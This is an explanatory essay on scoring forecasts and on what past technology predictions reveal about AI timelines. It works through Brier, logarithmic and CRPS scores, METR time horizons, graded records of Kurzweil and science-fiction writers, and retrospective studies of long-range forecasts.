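# What the track record of short-range technology forecasts says about AI timelines

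## AI timelines and how forecasts are scored

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence (AI) reaches a stated level of ability, usually one near human level. That level is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AGI commonly means systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. HLMI is the usual term in surveys of researchers, and its definition varies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives one definition in which machines match a typical human in most professions and another in which they outperform people at every task.

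Governments and companies plan around forecasts of when AI will match people in general, but nobody can score those forecasts in time to help with the planning. A forecast of 2040 can be scored around 2040, and even then a single outcome is too little to tell skill from luck. So people score forecasts that come due sooner, on things like test scores and prices, and use that record to judge the long-range ones. Sarma and colleagues warn that this inference may fail, because a forecaster can be reliable on whether an AI will pass 90% on a given test but not on when AI will match people in general.

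Most people summarize a timeline by its median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. This leaves out most of the distribution. Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Lena, both have a median of 2035. Ruth puts 1% on human-level AI before the end of 2027 and is nearly certain of it by 2045. Lena puts 20% before the end of 2027 and another 20% after 2070. Despite their shared median, they differ twentyfold on the chance of arrival before the end of 2027. If that year ends without human-level AI, Ruth's median barely moves. Lena has to drop a fifth of her distribution, and her median moves to the date by which she previously put the chance at 60%.

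In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks arrives before 2028. They moved to this view partly because AI appears to be speeding up AI progress sooner than they had forecast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based distributions gave under a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. They now infer a speed-up of that size from an outside evaluator's estimate for one company. The evaluator's range was wide, so this is weaker evidence of a forecasting error than a failed yes/no forecast would be.

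### Forecasters and questions

Domain experts are people who know the subject, whatever their forecasting record. Superforecasters are generalists who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Members of the public serve mainly as a comparison group. Prediction-market traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a rough probability. Leaders of AI companies can see unreleased systems, but their companies have a financial stake in fast progress. Scenario writers tell a dated story of how events will go, as Lifland and others did in *AI 2027* (2025), and readers can check each claim as its date passes. For AGI dates, Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for weighing subject knowledge against forecasting skill.

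Forecasters answer three kinds of question. A yes/no question takes a single probability. A numeric question takes a distribution over a quantity, such as a benchmark score or the cost of hydrogen. A date question takes a distribution over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament that included a date question on the year in which AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. An AI timeline is an answer to a date question, and it implies a yes/no forecast for every year. All three kinds of question need a resolution, a ruling on what happened under criteria that the organisers fixed when they asked the question.

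A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve yes at any time before the deadline, but it can't resolve no until the deadline passes. Anyone who grades a batch of these questions in 2027 will therefore find only yeses, which makes forecasters who leaned towards fast progress look better than they should. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes how the forecasting platform handles a related problem. When a question resolves early, everyone gets a score of zero for the days left until its scheduled close. Otherwise forecasters could gain by predicting nearly 100% at the start and lowering their forecasts later.

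### Benchmarks and the task time horizon

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems. Benchmarks suit forecasting because they yield a number, by a known method, within months. But they become less useful as the top scores converge. MMLU, an exam across 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and many leading models then scored in the high 80s, as Sarma and colleagues recount. After that, there was little to learn from asking what next year's top score would be. Scores can also rise because test questions leaked into the training data, so a forecaster may predict a score correctly but misjudge the ability it is meant to measure.

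METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced a different kind of measure in March 2025. The task time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the recipe. For most tasks METR pays professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs the AI six times on every task. Then it fits a logistic curve,

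p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b·log t))),

where t is the human time, p is the AI's chance of success, and a and b are the fitted constants. The 50% horizon is the t at which p equals one half. The 80% horizon comes off the same curve and is shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the AI works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't cover every two-hour job, because the tasks tested are self-contained, can be marked by a program, and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Even on these tasks, GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of those that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

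From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR had warned in May that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then used.

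The estimated growth rate of time horizons seems more reliable than the estimates of the horizons themselves. In January METR (2026) put its historical error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the strongest models of the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. So whether some model passes 40 hours by June depends partly on how METR times its human testers.

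Doublings of the time horizon also vary in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The horizon depends heavily on the kind of work. METR found that it was 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

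### Scoring ten yes/no forecasts

Suppose Ruth forecasts whether AI will reach each of ten milestones by the end of 2027, and it reaches six.

| Question | Ruth's forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | No | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 10% | Yes | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 4 | 30% | No | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| 5 | 30% | Yes | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| 6 | 30% | Yes | 0.49 | −1.20 |
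| 7 | 60% | No | 0.36 | −0.92 |
| 8 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | −0.51 |
| 9 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | −0.51 |
| 10 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Average | 39% | 60% yes | 0.259 | −0.73 |

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so 0 is perfect and more negative scores are worse. Many statisticians flip the sign. Someone who said 50% every time would have averaged a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of −0.69. Ruth did slightly worse on both.

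Why square the gap, or take logarithms, when one could simply add up the probabilities that each forecaster gave to the truth? Metaculus answers with a die. The chance of a six is about 17%. Under the simple rule, a forecaster who says 17% averages 0.72 points and one who says 5% averages 0.80, so it pays to exaggerate. The Brier and logarithmic scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. For the Brier score the algebra is short. If someone believes q and states p, the score they should expect is

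q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p equals q.

These averages measure accuracy. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur, and checking it requires grouping the forecasts by the probability Ruth gave.

| Ruth said | Questions | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 30% | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 60% | 3 | 2 | 67% |
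| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

In every row, events happened more often than Ruth predicted, which is directional bias, a tendency to err one way. Her average forecast was 39% and 60% of the milestones arrived, so her forecasts were 21 points too low on average. But with only ten questions, six or more milestones would still arrive about 11% of the time if her probabilities were exactly right and the questions were independent. AI milestones in the same year are not independent, since one strong new model can settle several at once, and that makes lopsided results even more likely.

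Lena and a third forecaster, Omar, answer the same ten questions. Omar says 60% for every question. Lena says 10% for questions 1 and 2 and 90% for the other eight.

| | Average forecast | Bias | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 39% | 21 points too slow | 0.259 | −0.73 |
| Omar | 60% | none | 0.240 | −0.67 |
| Lena | 74% | 14 points too fast | 0.170 | −0.54 |

Omar is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because his answers do not help anyone tell one milestone from another. Lena's forecasts are sharp, meaning her probabilities are far from the middle, but they are biased. She gave eight events a 90% chance, and six happened. She still has the best score by some distance, because she separated likely events from unlikely ones better than the others did. Her Brier score would have improved to 0.152 if she had said 75% for those eight. The scoring does not favour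 people who expect fast progress. If every yes became a no and every probability p became 1 − p, all the scores would stay the same, but Lena's forecasts would be too slow instead of too fast.

The two scores treat extreme forecasts differently. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the logarithmic score if the event happens and subtracts 2.3 if it doesn't. If Lena had said 99.9% instead of 90%, her Brier score would have been about 0.20, still the best of the three, but her log score would have been −1.40, easily the worst. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) points out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The choice between the two scores depends on how much a confident error should count, and people can reasonably disagree about that for AI milestones.

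### Intervals and whole distributions

For numbers and dates, forecasters often give an 80% interval, a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing the answer, usually with a 10% chance that the answer is below it and a 10% chance that it is above. About forty out of fifty such intervals should contain the outcome. If only twenty-five do, the forecaster was overconfident. If forty do but the other ten outcomes all lie above their ranges, the ranges were about the right width but too low. However, a forecaster can easily game this count by giving absurdly wide ranges on four questions out of five and an extremely narrow one on the fifth, which would produce a hit rate of exactly 80%.

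The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) closes that loophole by grading the whole distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel describe it as the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. At each threshold x, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave to "the answer will be x or less" and the outcome, which is 1 if that statement turned out to be true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

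Suppose three people forecast the best AI score on a benchmark at the end of the year, and the answer is 70. Ruth spread her probability evenly from 40 to 60. Over that range her gap rises from 0 to 1, which adds 6.7. From 60 to 70 the gap stays at 1, because she was certain the answer would be lower, and this adds 10. Her CRPS is therefore 16.7. Omar spread his probability evenly from 30 to 90 and scores 6.7, while Lena spread hers from 60 to 80 and scores 1.7. A single guess of 50 would have scored 20, its distance from the answer. CRPS is in the units of the question, so scores in benchmark points, dollars and years need to be rescaled before they are averaged together.

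### Baselines and shared questions

How good a Brier score of 0.05 is depends on the questions. Even a forecaster who knew the exact chance q of each event would have an expected score of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. On a list of such unlikely events, a person who says 5% every time can expect a better score than 0.05 without reading the questions.

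A baseline is a simple forecast scored on the same questions to show how well someone could do without special insight. For yes/no questions, the crudest baseline is a constant 50%, and the past frequency of similar events is a tougher one. For numbers, two common mechanical baselines are that the present value will persist and that its recent rate of change will continue. Both are hard to beat, and in the 2022 tournament individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat either. The review *Forecasting* (2020) defines a skill score as the percentage by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on the baseline's. Against a constant 50%, Lena's skill score is 32%, Omar's is 4% and Ruth's is −4%. Skill scores are not proper, so they are better for summarizing results afterwards than for awarding prizes.

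Metaculus publishes two scores, both based on the logarithmic score. The Baseline score gives 0 to a constant 50% forecast and +100 to a perfect yes/no forecast. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not. The Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, times 100, so the scores on any question sum to zero. On the ten questions, leaving aside Metaculus's averaging over time, Lena's average Peer score would be +15.8, Omar's −3.5 and Ruth's −12.3. Omar's is negative even though he did better than chance, because the Peer score depends on who else is forecasting, and against a weak field his would be positive.

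To compare two forecasters, Waghmare and Ziegel average each one's scores over the same list of cases and prefer the forecaster with the lower average. Averages from different lists are not comparable, since a forecaster can improve an average by skipping the hard questions. The date of the forecast also matters, because someone who answers in November has seen ten months of news that a January forecaster had not. Metaculus's "spot" scores count only the forecast standing at one set time.

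## Choosing and grading past predictions

Ruth, Omar and Lena answered the same ten questions, gave probabilities, and had rules that settled each outcome. Most published predictions about technology come from books, talks and interviews, usually without probabilities and often without dates. Graders have to decide what counts as a prediction before judging whether it came true, and they decide very differently. The inventor Ray Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86%, while an outside grader put it at 7%.

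### Drawing up the list

A forecaster can avoid much of this trouble by fixing the list in advance. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of predictions with dates attached on January 1, 2018, to temper expectations he saw as overexcited. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks 2020) repeats his promise to review them every New Year's Day for 32 years. Readers have the whole list, so he can't quietly leave out his misses, but he grades the predictions himself, which is a weakness.

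Anyone who chooses which predictions to grade after the outcomes are known needs a rule that doesn't depend on those outcomes, such as grading a whole book or everyone on an existing list. Dan Luu, a programmer who graded futurists in 2022, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones. For the physicist Michio Kaku, he graded a book from its first page to somewhere in the middle rather than picking passages. Everyone he could grade from the list did badly, so for contrast he added people he remembered as accurate, which he admits could introduce bias. Their predictions may show how good predictors think, but can't be used to estimate how often such people are right, because he chose them for their accuracy.

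Even a complete collection of published predictions may be unrepresentative. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become AI experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Published dates for human-level AI may therefore be earlier than the dates informed people in general would give.

The grading rules also have to be set before grading begins. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, a call for volunteer graders, told them to ignore how trivial a prediction was and explained how to treat dates. For example, a prediction of a major pandemic "in 2018" would be graded false or weakly false, but a prediction of one "around 2018" would be graded true or weakly true.

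More than one person should grade the predictions, and someone else should check the calculations. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reported that experts' predicted dates for AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and both men agreed with her.

### Date questions that are still open

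Grading should also count unresolved predictions. Suppose forecasters answered 20 date questions, and on each one gave a 30% chance that the event would have happened by now. If they are calibrated, about six of the events have happened. All six came before the forecasters' median dates, which are still in the future. A grader who looks only at resolved questions will find that every event came earlier than expected, even though the forecasters were calibrated.

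That grader would find the same pattern if the forecasters had been badly wrong in the other direction. If only two of the 20 events had happened, the forecasters would probably have overestimated the pace of progress, but both events would have come early. A grader can avoid this mistake by adding up the probabilities for all 20 questions, which gives six, and comparing that total with the number of events that happened. If the questions are independent, calibrated forecasters will see between four and eight events about 78% of the time, and two or fewer about 4% of the time.

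Grading predictions before their dates arrive makes sceptics look worse than they are. Brooks labels some predictions "no earlier than" a date, and such a prediction can be proved wrong before that date but not right. Early grading has the same effect on yes/no questions that have a deadline.

Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, met this problem in 2021 when he went through all 259 AI questions on Metaculus. He used the community's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life. Seven of the 41 date questions had resolved. Six of the seven resolved early, and five of those came before the date by which forecasters had given the event a 25% chance. On their own, the resolved questions look like strong evidence that AI was moving faster than people expected, but Dillon also counted the questions that were still open.

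| Forecast chance of having resolved by then | Questions | Expected to resolve | Did resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| All | 41 | 5.75 to 16 | 7 |

The total of seven is near the bottom of the expected range. Of the 11 questions with a forecast of 25% or more, forecasters should have expected at least 5.75 to resolve, and four did. Commenters thought one more of the top five should have counted, which would raise the count to five. The full set is small, so it only weakly suggests that forecasters expected AI progress to be slightly faster than it was, and the resolved questions alone suggest the opposite.

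The numeric questions don't have this problem, because they resolve whichever way progress goes. Of the 16 that concerned speed or safety, eight came out on the faster or less safe side of the forecast and eight on the slower or safer side, so the forecasters didn't lean either way. But they were badly overconfident. Only two answers, both counts of published papers, fell inside the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about eight should have been.

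Dillon also examined 41 yes/no questions about whether a development would happen by a date. The median forecasts implied about 17.5 developments, and 11 happened. If the questions were independent, calibrated forecasters would see 11 or fewer about 2.5% of the time, but AI milestones tend to be correlated. All of these questions ran for less than a year, and half for 77 days or less. The outcomes of a few depended on accidents of wording or effort. In one case, a system met the technical criteria, but nobody submitted the result to a journal, as the question required.

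The sample also lacked many AI questions that were overdue for resolution. The person who wrote many of them told Dillon that he intended to resolve up to 40 within a few weeks, but eighteen months later he had not done so. Dillon's findings rest on 64 resolved questions, so another 40 could have changed any of those findings.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics replied that nobody can predict that far ahead. To test that objection, he commissioned Arb Research to grade past predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their stories rather than their forecasts. Karnofsky says in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) that he found them by searching for the "Big Three" of science fiction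 and did not try anyone else first.

In about eight weeks, Arb gathered 475 files covering roughly a third of the three men's nonfiction and extracted the predictions it found. Contractors helped grade each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). Arb offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell they got it to correct. The table below shows the totals for predictions looking at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky's percentages leave out the ambiguous cases and near misses, while the last column counts them as wrong.

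| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, Karnofsky's method | Share right, strict method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky called Asimov's predictions impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad, and judged the overall record "fine". He argued that the writers were guessing off the cuff, and that people who now spend thousands of hours on AI forecasts should do better. He thought these people's forecasts would be worth taking seriously even if, like Asimov, they were right on only about half of the hard questions.

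Luu thinks this rounds up at every step. He would count a near miss as a miss and leave out only the ambiguous cases, so his figures would fall between the last two columns. He also disputes many of the grades. Arb gave the grade "unambiguously right" to a prediction that computers' ability to foster human creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Luu would not grade it, because a statement that something may happen can't turn out false. He would also leave out predictions that an existing trend will grow somewhat stronger, such as the prediction that the effects of pollution would become more apparent. He did not regrade the full set, so nobody knows how far his rules would lower the totals. He accepts that all three writers still did much better than the futurists he graded, even with near misses counted as misses.

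The evidence on dates is much thinner than the totals suggest. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Only 25 of the 458 were purely about technology, had a definite date and seemed difficult when the author made them. Eleven of these were right, seven were wrong and seven were ambiguous or near misses. Asimov's best predictions included one from 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be in the works. Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by 1983.

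The difficulty ratings are also questionable. Arb lowered Clarke's 1964 prediction of instant worldwide contact by satellite from four to three on its five-point scale, which removed it from the strictest group. Karnofsky disagreed and thought it was more impressive than any prediction that remained at level four. Clarke also did better on his difficult predictions (58%) than on the full set (47%), which is unexpected if the ratings measured difficulty. The numbers are small, so this may be chance, or a prediction may look more daring to a grader who knows it came true.

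Karnofsky's evidence supports his modest claim that thoughtful people can say some correct and non-obvious things about technology decades in advance. It is much less useful for judging an AI timeline, because that requires knowing whether such people get the dates right.

### Kurzweil's grades

Kurzweil attached dates to his predictions in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which described life in 2009, 2019 and later years. In January 2010 he reported that the book contained 108 predictions for 2009, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 were "essentially correct", by which he meant that they would come true within a few years. That October, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) counted 147 predictions, of which 115 were correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong.

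Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers to grade the same book independently. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) divided its forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements, which the volunteers graded on a five-point scale from true to false. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), 34 volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019 on the same scale. Luu worked alone from a Wikipedia list that mixed predictions for both years with some older ones. In the table, "nearly right" means "essentially correct" for Kurzweil and "weakly true" for the volunteers.

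| Grader | Predictions | Right | Right or nearly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 82% | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 78% | 86% |
| Volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | – | 42% |
| A separate volunteer group, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | – | 30% |
| Volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 3–13% | about 24% |
| Luu, 2022 | 59, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | 7% | – |

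Part of the gap between 86% and 7% arises because the two figures cover different lists of predictions. Kurzweil's 86% self-grade covers only his predictions for 2009, and his predictions for 2019 did much worse with independent graders. The fairest comparison is for 2009, where two groups of outsiders gave him 42% and 30%. Both scores are well below 86%, though both groups were small and most members of the first group graded only some of the statements.

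Three of Kurzweil's predictions show how a grader's choices move the total.

Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry such as wristwatches, rings, earrings". He marked this correct, partly because people carried phones and music players in their pockets and on their belt loops. He added that he had written "commonly" and had not claimed this of all computers. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), by the science journalist John Rennie, objects that Kurzweil reads everyday words creatively and then defends himself on the exact wording. If a phone in a pocket counts, the prediction had largely come true before he published it.

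For 2019 he predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use". Luu marked this wrong because it required both technologies to be in wide use, and only neural networks were. Someone who graded the two claims separately would record one hit and one miss. The strict grade obscures the most interesting part of the prediction, which is that he bet on neural networks in 1999, when that was far from an obvious choice.

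Kurzweil also expected a top supercomputer to reach 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion operations per second) by 2009. IBM was then building one, due to start running in 2012. One critic called the prediction laughably wrong, and Kurzweil called it a few years off.

These three predictions score zero out of three under strict grading, but three out of four if a lenient grader splits the sentence about neural networks into two predictions. The lenient grader also accepts predictions that came true only in pockets or up to three years late.

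Splitting a forecast into separate predictions can also add correct predictions that took no foresight. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list treated this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, even though anyone could have got the second right by assuming that nothing would change.

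The same grades for the same statements can give different totals, depending on how they are combined. Karnofsky took the 2020 results to mean that 12% of the predictions were true, but as Luu noticed, this was the share of individual grades that were "true", and some volunteers had skipped statements. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* (2022), a reply to Luu, counted the same data again. Three of the 105 predictions were true if the average grade had to be closer to "true" than to "weakly true", six if the median grade had to be "true", and 14 if "true" only had to be the most common grade. Much of this spread comes from vague wording. On a prediction about cochlear implants, the most common grade was "true", but many volunteers chose "false" or "weakly false". *Kurzweil’s predictions’ individual scores* lists the average and the spread for every statement, so readers can apply their own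 rule.

Luu's strictness also has drawbacks. He left three predictions unchecked because Kurzweil's score was already so low that the answers would not matter. Three more hits would indeed have raised it only from 7% to 11%, but a grader who checks predictions only when the result seems open will tend to confirm the first impression. Luu also dropped every prediction containing "may", which left the ones stated most confidently. If forecasters replaced "may", which can't be scored, with a probability such as 30%, graders could include their less confident predictions too.

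### How late is too late?

Kurzweil has a serious argument for leniency on dates. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a human in conversation. Kurzweil says that if this happened in 2033 instead, Kapor would win the money, but his own view of the future would have been essentially correct, because his critics expected it to take centuries if it happened at all.

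He has a point, and he would get credit for it under the CRPS, where a forecast of 2029 would be off by four years and a forecast of 2200 by 167. But that credit depends on recording how late the event was, which "essentially correct" leaves out. A four-year slip matters a great deal to anyone planning around an AI timeline. Sceptics should also get the same allowance, so that someone who said "not before 2030" about something that arrived in 2028 is nearly right too.

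Allowing predictions extra time to come true helps optimistic forecasters. Most of Kurzweil's predictions, once true, stay true, so his score should rise with each extra year. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* proposes grading his predictions for 2019 again in 2029, in case he was ten years early, and in 2039, in case things take twice as long as he thought. If his errors follow either pattern, a reader could correct his later dates for it.

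### What a hit rate leaves out

The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 bets out of 23. According to Luu, Caplan did this mainly by waiting for people to make rash claims and betting against them. Caplan's 100% and Kurzweil's 7% therefore depend partly on what each man chose to predict. Kurzweil's correct predictions in Luu's list were mostly safe, such as that there would be no global economic collapse, so his low score can't be excused by saying he made only bold predictions.

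Armstrong considered even 30% much better than chance because the predictions were so specific, but he had no baseline to compare it with. Readers of his results suggested creating one by asking non-experts which predictions they agree with when the predictions come out, then comparing their accuracy with the forecaster's. One reader remembered marking agreement and disagreement in the margins of Kurzweil's book as a high-school student, when the book was new, and offered to look for the copy.

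## Systematic reviews of past technology forecasts

To measure how well technology forecasts do in general, and not just those of a few famous futurists, researchers have collected forecasts from books, government reports and expert panels and checked how many came true. Hit rates for forecasts more than ten years ahead range from 14% to 76%, and much of that gap comes from differences in the grading rules.

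Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. General technical expertise helped a little at most, and expertise in the particular subject didn't help at all. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

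### A hundred innovations from 1967

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the 100 forecasts good and timely. Kahn and Wiener gave no percentages, but "very likely" events should happen much more than half the time, so their forecasts were overconfident.

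Albright also sorted the list into nine fields. The panel rated about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, compared with no more than about 50% in any other field. Albright's explanation is that the cost of computing and communications equipment was already falling steadily in 1967 while its performance rose, so a forecaster could extend both trends. As the equipment became cheaper, more people could afford to experiment with it, and their improvements kept both trends going.

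This is plausible, but Albright came up with it after seeing the results. The sample is also small, since 100 forecasts in nine fields is about 11 per field. Forecasts within a field are not independent either. If nine computing forecasts came true because electronics kept getting cheaper, Kahn and Wiener deserve credit for closer to one good judgment than nine.

### Method and lead time

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the way people make a forecast affects its accuracy. It used a study for the US Department of Defense that had checked 310 forecasts against later events. A forecast counted as a hit if the event came within 30% of the lead time on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was a hit if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

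In a study by Fye and colleagues, about 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were hits, compared with only 14% of longer ones, according to Kott and Perconti (2018) in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. Of the nine forecast attributes the team examined, only lead time and method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, with quantitative methods doing better than qualitative ones. Forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, but the team couldn't tell why from the data. They excluded forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers, so the 14% doesn't cover the lead times of many AI timelines.

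This study concludes that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. The conclusion rests on the finding that expert methods produced the most forecasts whose events had happened at all.

Carie Mullins, a member of the same team, led a larger follow-up in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, found 2,092 specific enough to assess, and could verify 1,055. Extrapolations of numeric trends again did better than opinion, and forecasts with short lead times did better than those with long ones. But the analysts left about half of the assessable forecasts unverified, which would make forecasters look more accurate than they were if successful technologies leave better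 records than failed ones.

Open Philanthropy then paid for a third study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which covered only forecasts at least ten years ahead and added subjects such as population and the economy. Mullins verified 435 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Under the same 30% rule, 152 (35%) were hits. The table below leaves out 12 extreme misses, as the study's statistical tests did, and two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. The last column is the share of forecasts whose events had happened, on time or not.

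| Method | Forecasts | Hits | Happened at any date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 78 | 49% | 67% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% |

Expert opinion came last of the five methods on both measures, which contradicts the idea that experts are good at predicting whether something will happen but bad at predicting when. However, the comparison is really between documents, because all but one of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study and all the qualitative trend forecasts came from a single NASA report. The quantitative trend forecasts came from three documents, with hit rates of 68% for a NASA report on space, 43% for a United Nations report on urban population, and 20% for a United Nations report on agriculture. The gap between the best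 and worst of these is wider than the gap between quantitative trends and expert opinion.

Mullins also concludes that every method beat an uninformed guess, which would succeed an estimated 21% of the time. The data support this for trend analysis, models and scenarios, but the experts succeeded 17% of the time. Mullins assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and tested for strong evidence that it was worse. There was no such evidence for the experts, but that doesn't show they were better than guessing.

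### Does accuracy fall with lead time?

The 2018 study seems to contradict the earlier two on lead time. Its hit rates were 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond that, and Mullins found no significant difference between them.

But the 30% rule becomes easier to satisfy as lead time grows. A ten-year forecast is a hit if the event falls in a particular seven-year window, while a 30-year forecast has a 19-year window. The study estimates that a guess would succeed 12% of the time for a ten-year forecast, 23% for a 21-year forecast and 38% for a 36-year forecast. The ten-year forecasts therefore did nearly three times as well as guessing, and the longest ones did little or no better. These estimates rest on the crude assumption that an event is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 59-year span. Still, a flat hit rate under this rule suggests that accuracy falls as lead time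 grows.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out a second problem with the rule. The study treats every forecast as a claim that something will first happen in about a certain year, which makes sense for an invention but not for a quantity. Suppose someone predicted in 1970 that a country would have 50 million people in 2000. If the population was 49.9 million in 2000 but didn't reach 50 million until 2015, the forecast would be a miss, though it was off by only 0.2%. If the population passed 50 million in 1992 and reached 60 million by 2000, the forecast would be a hit.

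A 1964 forecast said that the military would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. The researchers matched this to the bazooka, which dates from 1942, so the forecast was 42 years too late. They suspected that they had misread it, since the forecasters presumably knew about bazookas.

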